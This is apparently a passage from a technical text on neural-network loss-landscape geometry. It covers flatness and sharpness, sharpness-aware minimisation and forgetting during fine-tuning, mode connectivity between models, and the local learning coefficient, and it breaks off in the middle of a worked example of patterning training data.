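A small penalty on squared weights moves the toy network close to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). These are also the flattest points of its two valleys, because the sharpness on the valley floor is 2(a² + b²). Many researchers have deliberately looked for flat solutions. Some claim that a flatter solution predicts better on new data, and others that it keeps more of its abilities when someone later changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

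### The case for flat solutions

In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights in which the error stays roughly constant, and argued that such minima should generalise well. They reasoned that weights in a flat minimum can be recorded less precisely. If the loss barely changes when a weight moves by 0.05, one decimal place is enough, but if it barely changes only for moves of up to 0.00005, we need four. A network that takes fewer digits to describe is simpler in this sense, so it is less likely to have memorised chance details of the training data.

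In later experiments, minima that generalised well tended to be flatter than those that did not. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) acknowledge this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, but argue that the usual definitions of flatness cannot explain it.

### Changing the sharpness without changing the function

The toy network computes the same function at (1, 1) and (4, 1/4), but its sharpness is 4 at the first point and 32.1 at the second.

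Dinh and colleagues proved that ReLU networks have the same freedom. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves every output unchanged. It also divides the curvature along each of the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies the curvature along each of the second's by α². Moving from (1, 1) to (4, 1/4) is the case α = 4, where the curvature along a falls from 2 to 0.125 and the curvature along b rises from 2 to 32. By choosing α, we can make any minimum with a non-zero Hessian as sharp as we like. So whenever one network generalises better than another, we can rescale the better one to be the sharper of the two without changing its outputs.

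Measuring the size of the basin instead doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. In the toy network, the strip of low loss around the curve of solutions narrows as it continues, but so slowly that its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, every minimum with non-zero weights in both layers has a basin of infinite volume, so all of these minima are equally flat by this measure.

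A third measure is the highest loss within a fixed distance of the solution. Within 0.01 of (1, 1), the loss reaches about 0.0002, but within 0.01 of (100, 1/100) it reaches 1. Dinh's group could not find a similar problem with a version that searches only a random subset of directions.

Sharpness depends on units as well. The loss (w − 1)² has a curvature of 2, but if we write w as 10u, the same loss becomes (10u − 1)², with a curvature of 200. Conversely, solutions that compute different functions can have the same curvature, as in the shape-and-colour network.

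The rescaling objection shows that sharpness alone can't explain generalisation, but training may never reach the rescaled networks. A learning rate of 0.1, for instance, rules out (4, 1/4). Flatness could therefore still go with good generalisation among networks trained in the same way. To meet the objection, researchers have designed measures that rescaling does not affect. One, relative flatness, multiplies curvatures by products of the weights. For the weight a in the toy network it gives a² × 2b², which is 2 at every solution. Another, the Fisher–Rao norm, measures how strongly the loss responds when all the weights grow in proportion.

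### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes flatness part of the objective. It minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so SAM approximates it. At each step it computes the gradient and moves the weights a distance ρ uphill along it. It then computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights, and uses the second gradient for an ordinary descent step:

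$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

Two gradients per step roughly double the compute.

At (4, 0.26), the toy network is slightly up the side of the valley, and the ordinary gradient is about (0.02, 0.32). With ρ = 0.05, SAM's uphill step leads to about (4.003, 0.310), where the gradient is about (0.15, 1.93). A very small descent step using the ordinary gradient leaves a² − b² unchanged. SAM descends using the gradient from the uphill point instead, which shrinks a² − b², so the weights drift along the valley towards (1, 1).

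On the valley floor, the worst loss within ρ is about ρ²/2 times the sharpness, or ρ²(a² + b²). For a small radius, SAM therefore acts in this valley like the previous section's penalty on squared weights, with λ = ρ². The drift along the floor changes no predictions, because every point there computes the same function. SAM can improve predictions only where the solutions it favours compute different functions from the ones it avoids.

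### Sharper networks that predict better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, argue that sharpness mainly reflects how complicated a function the network has learned. They first compare standard test functions of two variables. Himmelblau's function has four lowest points, all with the value zero, but its largest curvature at these points ranges from 80.6 to 133.8. A simple bowl has a largest curvature of 2 at its single lowest point, while Rosenbrock's function, which has a narrow curved valley, has a largest curvature of about 1,002 at its own. When they trained small networks to imitate such functions, the networks' sharpness varied with the target. They note that the comparison with test functions is only an illustration, because a function's curvature in its inputs is different from the curvature of a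 network's loss in its weights.

In a more informative experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate 100 points that lay on two rings, one inside the other. They moved the rings closer together in steps and trained 100 networks at each distance. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed, as measured by both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm. When they instead randomised some of the labels, which forced the networks to memorise, sharpness rose much further. A solution can therefore be sharp because the network has memorised labels or because a correct boundary passes close to the data.

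They then trained image classifiers with and without common forms of regularisation. For each of ten random seeds, every method used the same starting weights and data order. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Augmentation means training on randomly rotated and cropped copies of the photographs. Despite its name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper solution.

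| Training method | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The flattest networks were the least accurate, and SAM, which is meant to find flat solutions, produced sharper ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes a network robust in some important directions near its weights without making it flat by these broader measures.

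However, the networks did not all fit their training data equally well. Without regularisation, training accuracy was 100% and the loss was about 0.0001, while the two augmented versions reached training accuracies of about 99% and 98%. The curvature of cross-entropy falls as margins grow, so a network looks flat once training has pushed its loss close to zero, whether or not it generalises. The differences in the table may therefore come more from the training loss than from the complexity of the function. They also don't directly refute the original argument for flatness, which concerns solutions that fit equally well.

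The results do show that sharpness is an unreliable test of a network's quality. A ResNet-18 trained on completely random labels had a relative flatness of 47, far below the 4,971 of the best network. Sharper networks aren't always better, either. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, raising SAM's radius from 0.25 to 0.5 increased the norm from 8.7 to 14.8 but cut test accuracy from 83.5% to 62.9%. A radius of 0.0025 gave networks that were flatter and slightly more accurate than those trained without SAM. No single level of sharpness was best across tasks and architectures, so we can't use sharpness alone to predict which of two networks will generalise better.

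### Why flatness matters when the weights change

Fine-tuning adds some change Δ to the weights. If H is the Hessian of the original loss, then for small changes

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\Delta + \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta.$$

After long training the gradient is small, which leaves the last term. The loss added on the original data is therefore about

$$\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

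where κ is the curvature in the direction of the change. Halving the curvature halves the damage, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter.

Suppose the toy network's weights move by 0.05 straight up the side of the valley. From (1, 1), the formula gives a loss increase of ½ × 0.0025 × 4 = 0.005. From (4, 1/4), it gives ½ × 0.0025 × 32.1 = 0.040, eight times as much. The exact increases are 0.0052 and 0.0402. Moving along the valley floor adds almost nothing to the loss from either point.

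The rescaling objection does not apply to this use of sharpness. The networks at (1, 1) and (4, 1/4) make identical predictions, but the same change in weights affects them differently, and sharpness measures that difference.

But fine-tuning moves some networks further than others. Suppose we fine-tune the toy network until its output for input 1 is 1.1. The loss on the original target is then (1.1 − 1)² = 0.01 from either starting point. The flatter network moves about 0.069 and the sharper one only 0.025, which cancels the difference in curvature. Flatness reduces forgetting only if the flatter model can learn the new task without moving correspondingly further. A fair experiment must therefore compare models that have learned the new task equally well.

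Random noise and rounding do not adjust to the network in this way. If we add independent noise with variance γ² to each weight, the expected loss rises by about γ²/2 times the trace of the Hessian, which is 2γ² at (1, 1) and 16γ² at (4, 1/4).

### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

A model that is better after pretraining can be worse after fine-tuning, contrary to what developers usually assume. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found cases of this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about one billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining, and fine-tuned each on conversations with an assistant. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) was better than the 2.3-trillion-token version before fine-tuning, but afterwards it scored up to 3% lower on a test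 of following instructions and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. Its results matched those of a version pretrained on half as much text.

All these versions came from one training run whose learning rate fell over time, so the amount of text was not the only difference between them. Springer and colleagues also did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion weights, at up to 3 trillion tokens. To rule out the learning rate as the cause, they trained models of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. A fixed amount of random noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. At first the model improved faster than its fragility grew, but later this reversed, and more pretraining made the model worse after noise or fine-tuning.

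A lower learning rate for fine-tuning limits the damage but can also limit what the model learns. Even with the rate that worked best on each new task, very long pretraining worsened the fine-tuned model's predictions of ordinary web text for four of six datasets, and its performance on the new task itself for two of them.

They explain the effect exactly in a two-layer linear network trained to match a target matrix. As in the earlier matrix factorisation, training from small weights learns the largest components of the target first. Learning a component of size σ lowers the loss by σ², but it requires larger weights, which make the network more sensitive to noise. Noise of variance γ² on every weight then adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss, where d is the number of rows in each square matrix. If d is 10 and γ is 0.1, a component of size 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01 but adds 0.02 through noise.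 With this noise, learning a component lowers the expected loss only if its size is greater than 2dγ², which is 0.2 here. For fine-tuning, their theorem guarantees decline only when the new task differs enough from the original and nothing limits the change in the weights.

### Pretraining for flatness

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether training for flatness reduces this fragility. They did over 80 pretraining runs, mostly with models of 20 to 150 million weights, and 3,500 fine-tuning runs on code, mathematics, instructions and music. For each pretrained model, they tried many fine-tuning learning rates and recorded the loss on the new and original data, so that they could compare forgetting between models that had learned the new task equally well.

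Two models with 60 million weights were pretrained on 192 billion tokens, one with AdamW and the other with SAM. Fine-tuning on StarCoder, a dataset of computer code, raised the loss on the pretraining data by 0.5 for the AdamW model but only 0.1 for the SAM model, an 80% reduction in forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model was no better than the AdamW model, and in many of the comparisons it was slightly worse. SAM's advantage after fine-tuning grew with the length of pretraining. The advantage was smallest on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset, probably because that dataset resembles the pretraining text more closely.

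Models trained with SAM forgot less even when Watts and colleagues compared them with AdamW models that had the same pretraining loss. This comparison was meant to rule out the possibility that SAM helps only by learning more slowly, which would have the same effect as stopping AdamW early. SAM also helped when they fine-tuned with elastic weight consolidation, an existing method that penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task.

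Changes to the learning rate had similar effects without SAM's extra computation. Each increase in AdamW's peak rate reduced forgetting on StarCoder, up to the highest rate tested, which was ten times the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. This roughly fits the edge of stability, since training with large steps can't settle in sharp regions. Annealing, the gradual lowering of the learning rate at the end of training, removes that restriction. Annealing over the last 20% of training gave the best pretrained model, but annealing over the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the least forgetting. The AdamW models in the main comparison used the rates that were best for pretraining loss, so a higher rate might have achieved part of SAM's advantage with less computation.

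Because annealing matters so much, they also tried using SAM only during that phase. When annealing took up the last 10% of training, this kept much of SAM's benefit and added about 10% to the compute instead of doubling it. They then trained OLMo-2-1B, already pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, for another 50 billion tokens with a falling learning rate, once with AdamW and once with SAM. The average benchmark score was 43.2 with AdamW and 42.9 with SAM.

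After further training on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the AdamW version. It lost 22% less after training on StackMathQA and 35% less after Tülu-3. The paper reports no gain on MusicPile, a music dataset, in its conclusion, but reports an improvement on all four datasets in its results section.

Watts's group also tested quantisation, which saves memory by rounding weights to a small set of values. With 4 bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values before scaling. After rounding, the AdamW version's average score across ten benchmarks fell from 43.2 to 38.9, while the SAM version ended at 40.6. If both drops are measured from 43.2, the SAM version's is 40% smaller. But most of the difference comes from the mathematics test GSM8K, where the AdamW version scored 21.6 after rounding and the SAM version 35.2.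 Without GSM8K, the SAM version's drop is about 17% smaller. Both versions also came from a single random seed, so the size of the gain at this scale is uncertain.

### Is lower curvature the reason?

Theory suggests that, with small batches, SAM lowers the Hessian's trace, the sum of all the curvatures. A lower trace need not mean lower curvature in the direction that fine-tuning will take, which SAM cannot target because it is unknown during pretraining. Watts and colleagues therefore measured the curvature along the actual change in weights when they fine-tuned their 60-million-weight models on StarCoder. This curvature rose as pretraining continued, but more slowly with SAM than with AdamW, and higher peak learning rates lowered it.

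These measurements fit the curvature explanation but don't prove it. The direction of the weight change depends on the pretrained model, so it varies between the models being compared. The formula ½‖Δ‖²κ also usually predicted more forgetting than occurred. It was accurate after short pretraining or gentle fine-tuning, but its overestimate grew as either was extended. In those cases, the weights had moved too far for the curvature at the starting point to describe the surface.

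There is still fairly strong evidence that flatter pretrained models forget less when the models are small, because several ways of lowering curvature had the same effect and the gain remained when pretraining loss was equal. For larger models, the evidence comes mainly from the one-billion-weight experiment. Watts's group tested supervised fine-tuning and quantisation but not reinforcement learning, and measured forgetting through average loss and general benchmarks. These averages could stay steady even if fine-tuning removed a narrow behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

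## Can geometry tell apart models that give the same answers for different reasons?

Suppose every training photograph of a boat shows water and every photograph of a car shows a road. One classifier learns to recognise the object and another learns the background. Both label every training image correctly and disagree only on unusual images, such as a boat on a trailer. Training loss can't tell these classifiers apart, and sharpness may not either, since the shape-and-colour network has the same Hessian at every solution. Researchers have also tried measuring whether the loss stays low on the straight line between two models, and how fast the low-loss region around a model shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered.

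### Averaging two models

If two networks have the same architecture, we can average their weights in any proportion:

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss at θ_t exceeds the same weighted average of the two networks' losses. When the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Nagarajan and Kolter probably made the first such observation in 2019, with two small networks that started from the same weights but saw the data in different orders. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues copied networks at different points in training and continued training each copy with different random batches. Copies made at the start could end up separated by a barrier, but those made a little later ended in one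 linearly connected region. *Model Merging* (2026) notes that standard vision models reach this point early in training.

Networks trained independently usually have a barrier between them, often because their neurons are in a different order. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Swapping the units doesn't change the function, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes both input weights zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every x. Two networks are therefore typically linearly connected only if they shared early training or if one network's neurons are reordered to match the other's, as *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) explains.

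### When do two models share a mechanism?

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) ask whether barriers also reflect differences in what the networks rely on. To define a shared mechanism, they list the attributes of an input, such as shape and background, and change one at a time. A model is invariant to an attribute if changing it does not raise the model's loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

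This definition is coarse. In the shape-and-colour network, the solutions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) count as similar because both use shape and colour, but the first outputs 0.8 for a round green object and the second outputs 0.2. The definition also depends on which attributes the experimenter thinks to change.

To create models with known differences, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs at a position that depended on the class. The box is easier to learn than the object, so networks come to rely on it. The researchers then tested each network on photographs with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the photograph swapped for one of another class while the box stayed in place.

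The straight line between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them crossed a loss barrier, even after reordering the neurons, but a curved path could connect them at low loss on the training task. The solutions of a large enough network form a connected set, so such a path exists whether or not two networks use the same mechanisms. The shape of the path might still indicate whether they do.

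Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if two solutions cannot be linearly connected, "up to architectural symmetries", they must use different mechanisms. Although the abstract presents this as demonstrated, the paper proves it only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and otherwise supports it with experiments on image classifiers. The paper also cites simultaneous work by Juneja and colleagues (2022), who found that language classifiers without a linear connection relied on different attributes of the text.

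The toy network with output abx shows why the condition about symmetries is necessary. The points (100, 1/100) and (1/100, 100) compute the same function, but the loss on the line between them rises above six million. This barrier comes from rescaling the two layers, not from a difference in mechanism.

The converse of the conjecture is false, because models that use different mechanisms can still be linearly connected. In the shape-and-colour network, (1, 0) uses only shape and (0, 1) uses only colour, but every point on the line between them satisfies w₁ + w₂ = 1, so there is no barrier. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models. They suggest that different mechanisms can be linearly connected only if they are similarly complex, as shape and colour are here.

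### Fine-tuning can leave the cue in use

Lubana and colleagues next took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still used the box whenever one was present, because nothing in the new photographs penalised doing so.

Large learning rates did produce a barrier, and the resulting networks ignored the box. But large steps can also destroy useful features from pretraining, which removes much of the reason to fine-tune. The mechanism also changed when every original training image contained a correct box. Those networks had learned nothing about the objects, so they had to learn the clean task from scratch.

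The experiments are better evidence for the warning about fine-tuning than the conjecture is. The conjecture covers only pairs of models separated by a barrier, so it doesn't apply to a fine-tuned model that remains connected to its original. Such a model could have stopped using the cue, and only the tests with altered images show that it still uses it.

### Pushing a model out of its basin

Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), which Lubana and colleagues proposed, deliberately creates a barrier between the new model and the old one. It minimises

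$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_t\big|\,1 - L_{\text{cue}}(\theta_t)\,\big| + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar r_k^{\text{cue}} - \bar r_k^{\text{clean}}\big\|^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on images without the cue. The second term pushes the loss on images with the cue up to 1 at θ_t, a random point on the line between the current weights and the original ones. Without this target, the optimiser could keep raising the barrier forever, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The third term reduces the difference between the network's average internal activity with and without the cue for each of the K classes.

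The table shows ResNet-18's average test accuracy over three runs when 60% of the original CIFAR-10 training images contained a box. Each method then used 2,500 images without boxes. In the last column, an answer counts as correct if it matches the class the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Correct box, swapped photograph |
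|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last layer only | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Last layer, then all layers | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the networks did well on clean photographs but still followed the box rather than the object. With CBFT, the box made little difference, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than two points.

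CBFT worked less well on CIFAR-100, where the cue was a box whose colour and position together encoded the class. A network that ignores the cue would be expected to score 1% on swapped photographs, because there are 100 classes. After CBFT, the network scored 14.6% when 60% of the original images had the cue and 46.0% when 90% did. In the 90% case, ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate did better, scoring 30.9%.

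These results are only indirect evidence for the conjecture, because CBFT's third term trains the network to ignore the cue whether or not a barrier exists. However, Lubana and colleagues report that both added terms were important, with the barrier term changing the mechanism and the third term selecting the desired one. To use the method, the designer must know the cue and have images with and without it.

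### What later work says about barriers

Recent research has mostly examined what causes barriers, and its findings make them harder to interpret. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) found that as networks were made wider, averaging the weights of two models gave steadily better results until the averaged model performed as well as the originals, even without reordering neurons. The size of a barrier therefore depends on width as well as on what the networks have learned.

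Accounting for symmetries is also harder than the conjecture suggests. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks whose design prevents neurons from swapping places, for example because some of each neuron's weights are fixed. Neurons in these networks can still exchange roles if the inputs are redundant. For example, a neuron that receives no input from one pixel can recover its value from neighbouring pixels that vary with it. Such an exchange preserves the network's outputs on realistic inputs but may change them on other inputs, so it isn't an exact symmetry of the architecture. A barrier that remains after correcting for exact symmetries may therefore come from neurons exchanging roles in this way.

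In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) applied linear connectivity to large language models. For three models with 8 to 9 billion weights each, they trained one LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on a task in English and another on the same task in a different language, then tested mixtures of the two in the second language. For language inference and question answering, accuracy hardly changed along most of the paths between the two adapters.

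Only four combinations of model and language were usable for mathematics, because in the others fine-tuning in the target language made the model worse. None of the four pairs of adapters met the criterion for connection. In two pairs, accuracy dipped between adapters that performed about equally well. In the other two, accuracy rose towards the adapter trained in the target language, which reflects a difference in ability and can happen without a barrier. Training only the early or middle layers of the English adapter further, on 500 examples in the target language, connected most of the pairs. The study shows that the test is practical at this scale, but it compares the adapters' performance, not the attributes they rely on.

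The conjecture remains open. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, still describes it as a conjecture and warns that models with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. If we know which cue the models might rely on, we can test this more directly by changing the cue in the inputs. A barrier would be most useful as a warning when we don't know the cue, but then we also can't easily rule out misaligned neurons as its cause.

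### How fast does the low-loss region shrink?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes a single solution, so it avoids the problem of aligning two networks. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at the solution. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define the coefficient as

$$\lambda = -\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\,\log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

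Halving the tolerance therefore divides the volume by about 2^λ, where λ is unrelated to weight decay. The definition of λ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

| Loss near the solution | Region within tolerance ε | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
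| w⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| a² + b² | Disc of area πε | 1 |
| (ab − 1)² | Strip of width proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

If the loss curves upward in every direction, each weight adds ½ to the coefficient, so N weights give N/2. Flat directions add nothing. In Cooper's setting, a million weights that fit 50,000 independent examples have a coefficient of 25,000 instead of 500,000. The coefficient also reflects differences that the Hessian does not capture, such as the extra room around the minimum of w⁴. The volume sometimes has an additional logarithmic factor. For the loss (ab)², V(ε) near the origin is roughly proportional to ε^(1/2) log(1/ε), because two lines of solutions cross there.

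Unlike sharpness, the coefficient does not change when we rescale the layers. It is ½ at both (1, 1) and (4, 1/4), because rescaling narrows the strip by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast it shrinks. However, different mechanisms can have the same coefficient. In the shape-and-colour network, it is ½ at every solution, whichever attribute the network uses. The coefficient differs between two mechanisms only if they leave the weights different amounts of freedom.

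### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of a million dimensions. Researchers instead start at the trained weights w* and run stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with random noise added to every step. An extra term, like a spring, pulls the weights back towards w* so that they stay in the neighbourhood. The estimate is

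$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\overline{L} - L(w^*)\big),$$

where L̄ is the average loss during the noisy run, n is the number of training examples, and β controls the noise, with a smaller β meaning more noise. If nβ is 30 and the noise raises the average loss by 0.5, the estimate is 15.

This works because weights with more freedom can move further before the loss rises. For the loss w², the noise raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), which gives an estimate of ½. For w⁴, it raises the average loss by 1/(4nβ), which gives ¼.

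*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight noisy runs of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each run, leaving 12,000 loss measurements. The estimates for each training run took about an hour on one specialised chip.

Stable estimates require carefully chosen settings. Across five experiments, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) needed step sizes that differed by a factor of up to 300. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that no theorem guarantees that the noisy runs converge. Its method gives exact answers, but only for polynomials in two variables.

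The coefficient also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that a region's coefficient is the smallest of the coefficients of the points in it, so enlarging the region can lower its coefficient but never raise it. For example, the loss w⁴(w − 1)² has minima at 0 and 1. Close to 1 it behaves like (w − 1)² and has a coefficient of ½, but a neighbourhood of 1 that also includes 0 has a coefficient of ¼.

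Noisy sampling also can't reach the limit in the definition, so in practice the estimate describes the landscape at the scale of the noise. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w² has an exact coefficient of ½, because the squared term dominates very close to zero. But that term dominates only at losses below about 0.00000001, so an estimate with nβ = 30 would be close to ¼.

### Weighing loss against freedom

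The coefficient matters for training because of a result about Bayesian sampling. This is a more lenient version of guess and check that keeps a random draw of the weights with probability proportional to e^(−nL), where L is the average cross-entropy on the n training examples.

Consider the region around a solution with loss L*. Weights with a loss more than a few multiples of 1/n above L* contribute little, because the exponential factor is small. Those within about 1/n count almost fully. The total probability of the region is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL*) V(1/n), and V(1/n) is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). Taking logarithms and subtracting the result for solution B from the result for solution A gives

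$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n.$$

The approximation leaves out a constant and a term that grows only as log log n. If both solutions have the same loss, Bayesian sampling favours the one with the lower coefficient. For w⁴(w − 1)², the coefficients differ by ¼, so the odds in favour of the minimum at 0 should be about n^(1/4), or 10 to 1 when n is 10,000. Calculating the probabilities directly gives 10.3 to 1.

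When the losses differ, the result depends on the amount of data. Suppose A's coefficient is 5 lower than B's, but its loss is 0.0001 higher.

| Training examples, n | From the loss | From the coefficient | Log odds for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −1 | +46 | +45 |
| 100,000 | −10 | +58 | +48 |
| 1,000,000 | −100 | +69 | −31 |

Bayesian sampling overwhelmingly favours A, the solution with more freedom, at 100,000 examples, but just as clearly favours B, which fits slightly better, at a million. The preference switches from A to B at about 671,000 examples. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, while the coefficient term grows only as log n, so with enough data even a tiny advantage in loss outweighs any difference in the coefficients. Changing the kind of data can also change which solution is favoured, because it changes the coefficients.

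### Does SGD follow the Bayesian formula?

Practitioners train networks with SGD or AdamW rather than Bayesian sampling, so the formula may not predict which solution they get. For example, gradient descent with small steps on w⁴(w − 1)² ends at 1 from any starting point between ⅔ and 1, even if Bayesian sampling would put ten times as much probability on the region around 0. Wang and Murfet call the correspondence between SGD and Bayesian sampling a hypothesis and cite evidence from Mingard and colleagues (2021) that it holds approximately.

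Noise in training could help, but perhaps not enough. SGLD samples from the Bayesian distribution in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that this would take unrealistically long for a neural network. Even in the one-weight example, where the loss between the two minima rises to about 0.022, a noisy run at β = 1 with 10,000 examples would need on the order of e^219 steps, or about 10^95, to cross from one to the other. Scherlis and Belrose add that SGD's distribution is also wrong on small scales, even within a single region.

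*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers a partial explanation of how training might favour solutions with more free directions without sampling the whole landscape. When noisy descent with a small learning rate moves along a connected set of minima, the noise pulls the weights towards parts of the set with more free directions, and the pull becomes extremely strong near those parts. The weights don't have to cross a barrier to get there. But the result requires a kind of smoothness that ReLU networks lack, and the random batches of SGD do not produce the same noise as SGLD.

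Measurements of real training runs provide some support for using the coefficient, but they don't settle whether SGD follows the formula. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that estimated coefficients in transformers change at the same points in training as known changes in the models' internal structure. Researchers matched them after the fact, however, and have not yet used the coefficient to predict such a change in advance. The coefficient could also track what a network has learned without influencing which solution SGD finds. Testing for that influence requires changing the coefficients of competing solutions and training new networks to see which solution they reach.

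## Can training data be chosen to favour one algorithm over another?

If training follows the Bayesian formula, changing the data to raise the local learning coefficient (LLC) of one solution should favour another equally good solution. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet tried this with a method they call patterning. They measured how individual training examples affect a property of a solution, then used this to work out which change in the data would produce the change they wanted in that property.

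### How one example affects a solution

A susceptibility is the rate at which a measured property changes as the training data shift slightly towards a chosen example. Physicists use the word for the response of a material's magnetisation to a magnetic field, and *Structural Inference* (2025) applied it to small language models. Suppose the property is φ, and we replace a small fraction h of the data with copies of example x. The susceptibility is

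$$\chi_x = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_x - L\big].$$

Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over weights near the solution, ℓₓ is the loss on x, and L is the average loss on all the data. The weights come from the same kind of noisy run that researchers use to estimate the LLC, and n and β mean the same as in that estimate.

We can calculate the effect from the covariance, without retraining. Counting x more heavily in the loss makes weight settings with a high loss on x less likely. If φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Suppose the noisy run visits two settings equally often. At one, φ is 1 and the loss on x is 0.2 above the average loss. At the other, φ is 3 and the loss on x is 0.6 above the average. The covariance is 0.2, so the susceptibility is −0.2, and adding copies of x would lower the average of φ.

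To study the local learning coefficient (LLC), Wang and Murfet let φ be the loss at the sampled weights minus the loss at the solution. The estimated LLC is nβ times the average of φ.

### From a wanted change to a change in the data

The susceptibilities form a matrix χ, with a row for each property and a column for each example or kind of data. For a small change dh in the data, the predicted change in the properties is dμ = χ dh, leaving out constant factors. Patterning reverses this:

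$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu,$$

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when the matrix is not square.

Take two solutions, A and B, and two kinds of data, X and Y. Suppose that adding one percentage point of X raises A's coefficient by 0.3 and B's by 0.1, while adding one point of Y raises them by 0.1 and 0.2. To favour A, we want to raise B's coefficient by 0.5 and leave A's unchanged. The required change is

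$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

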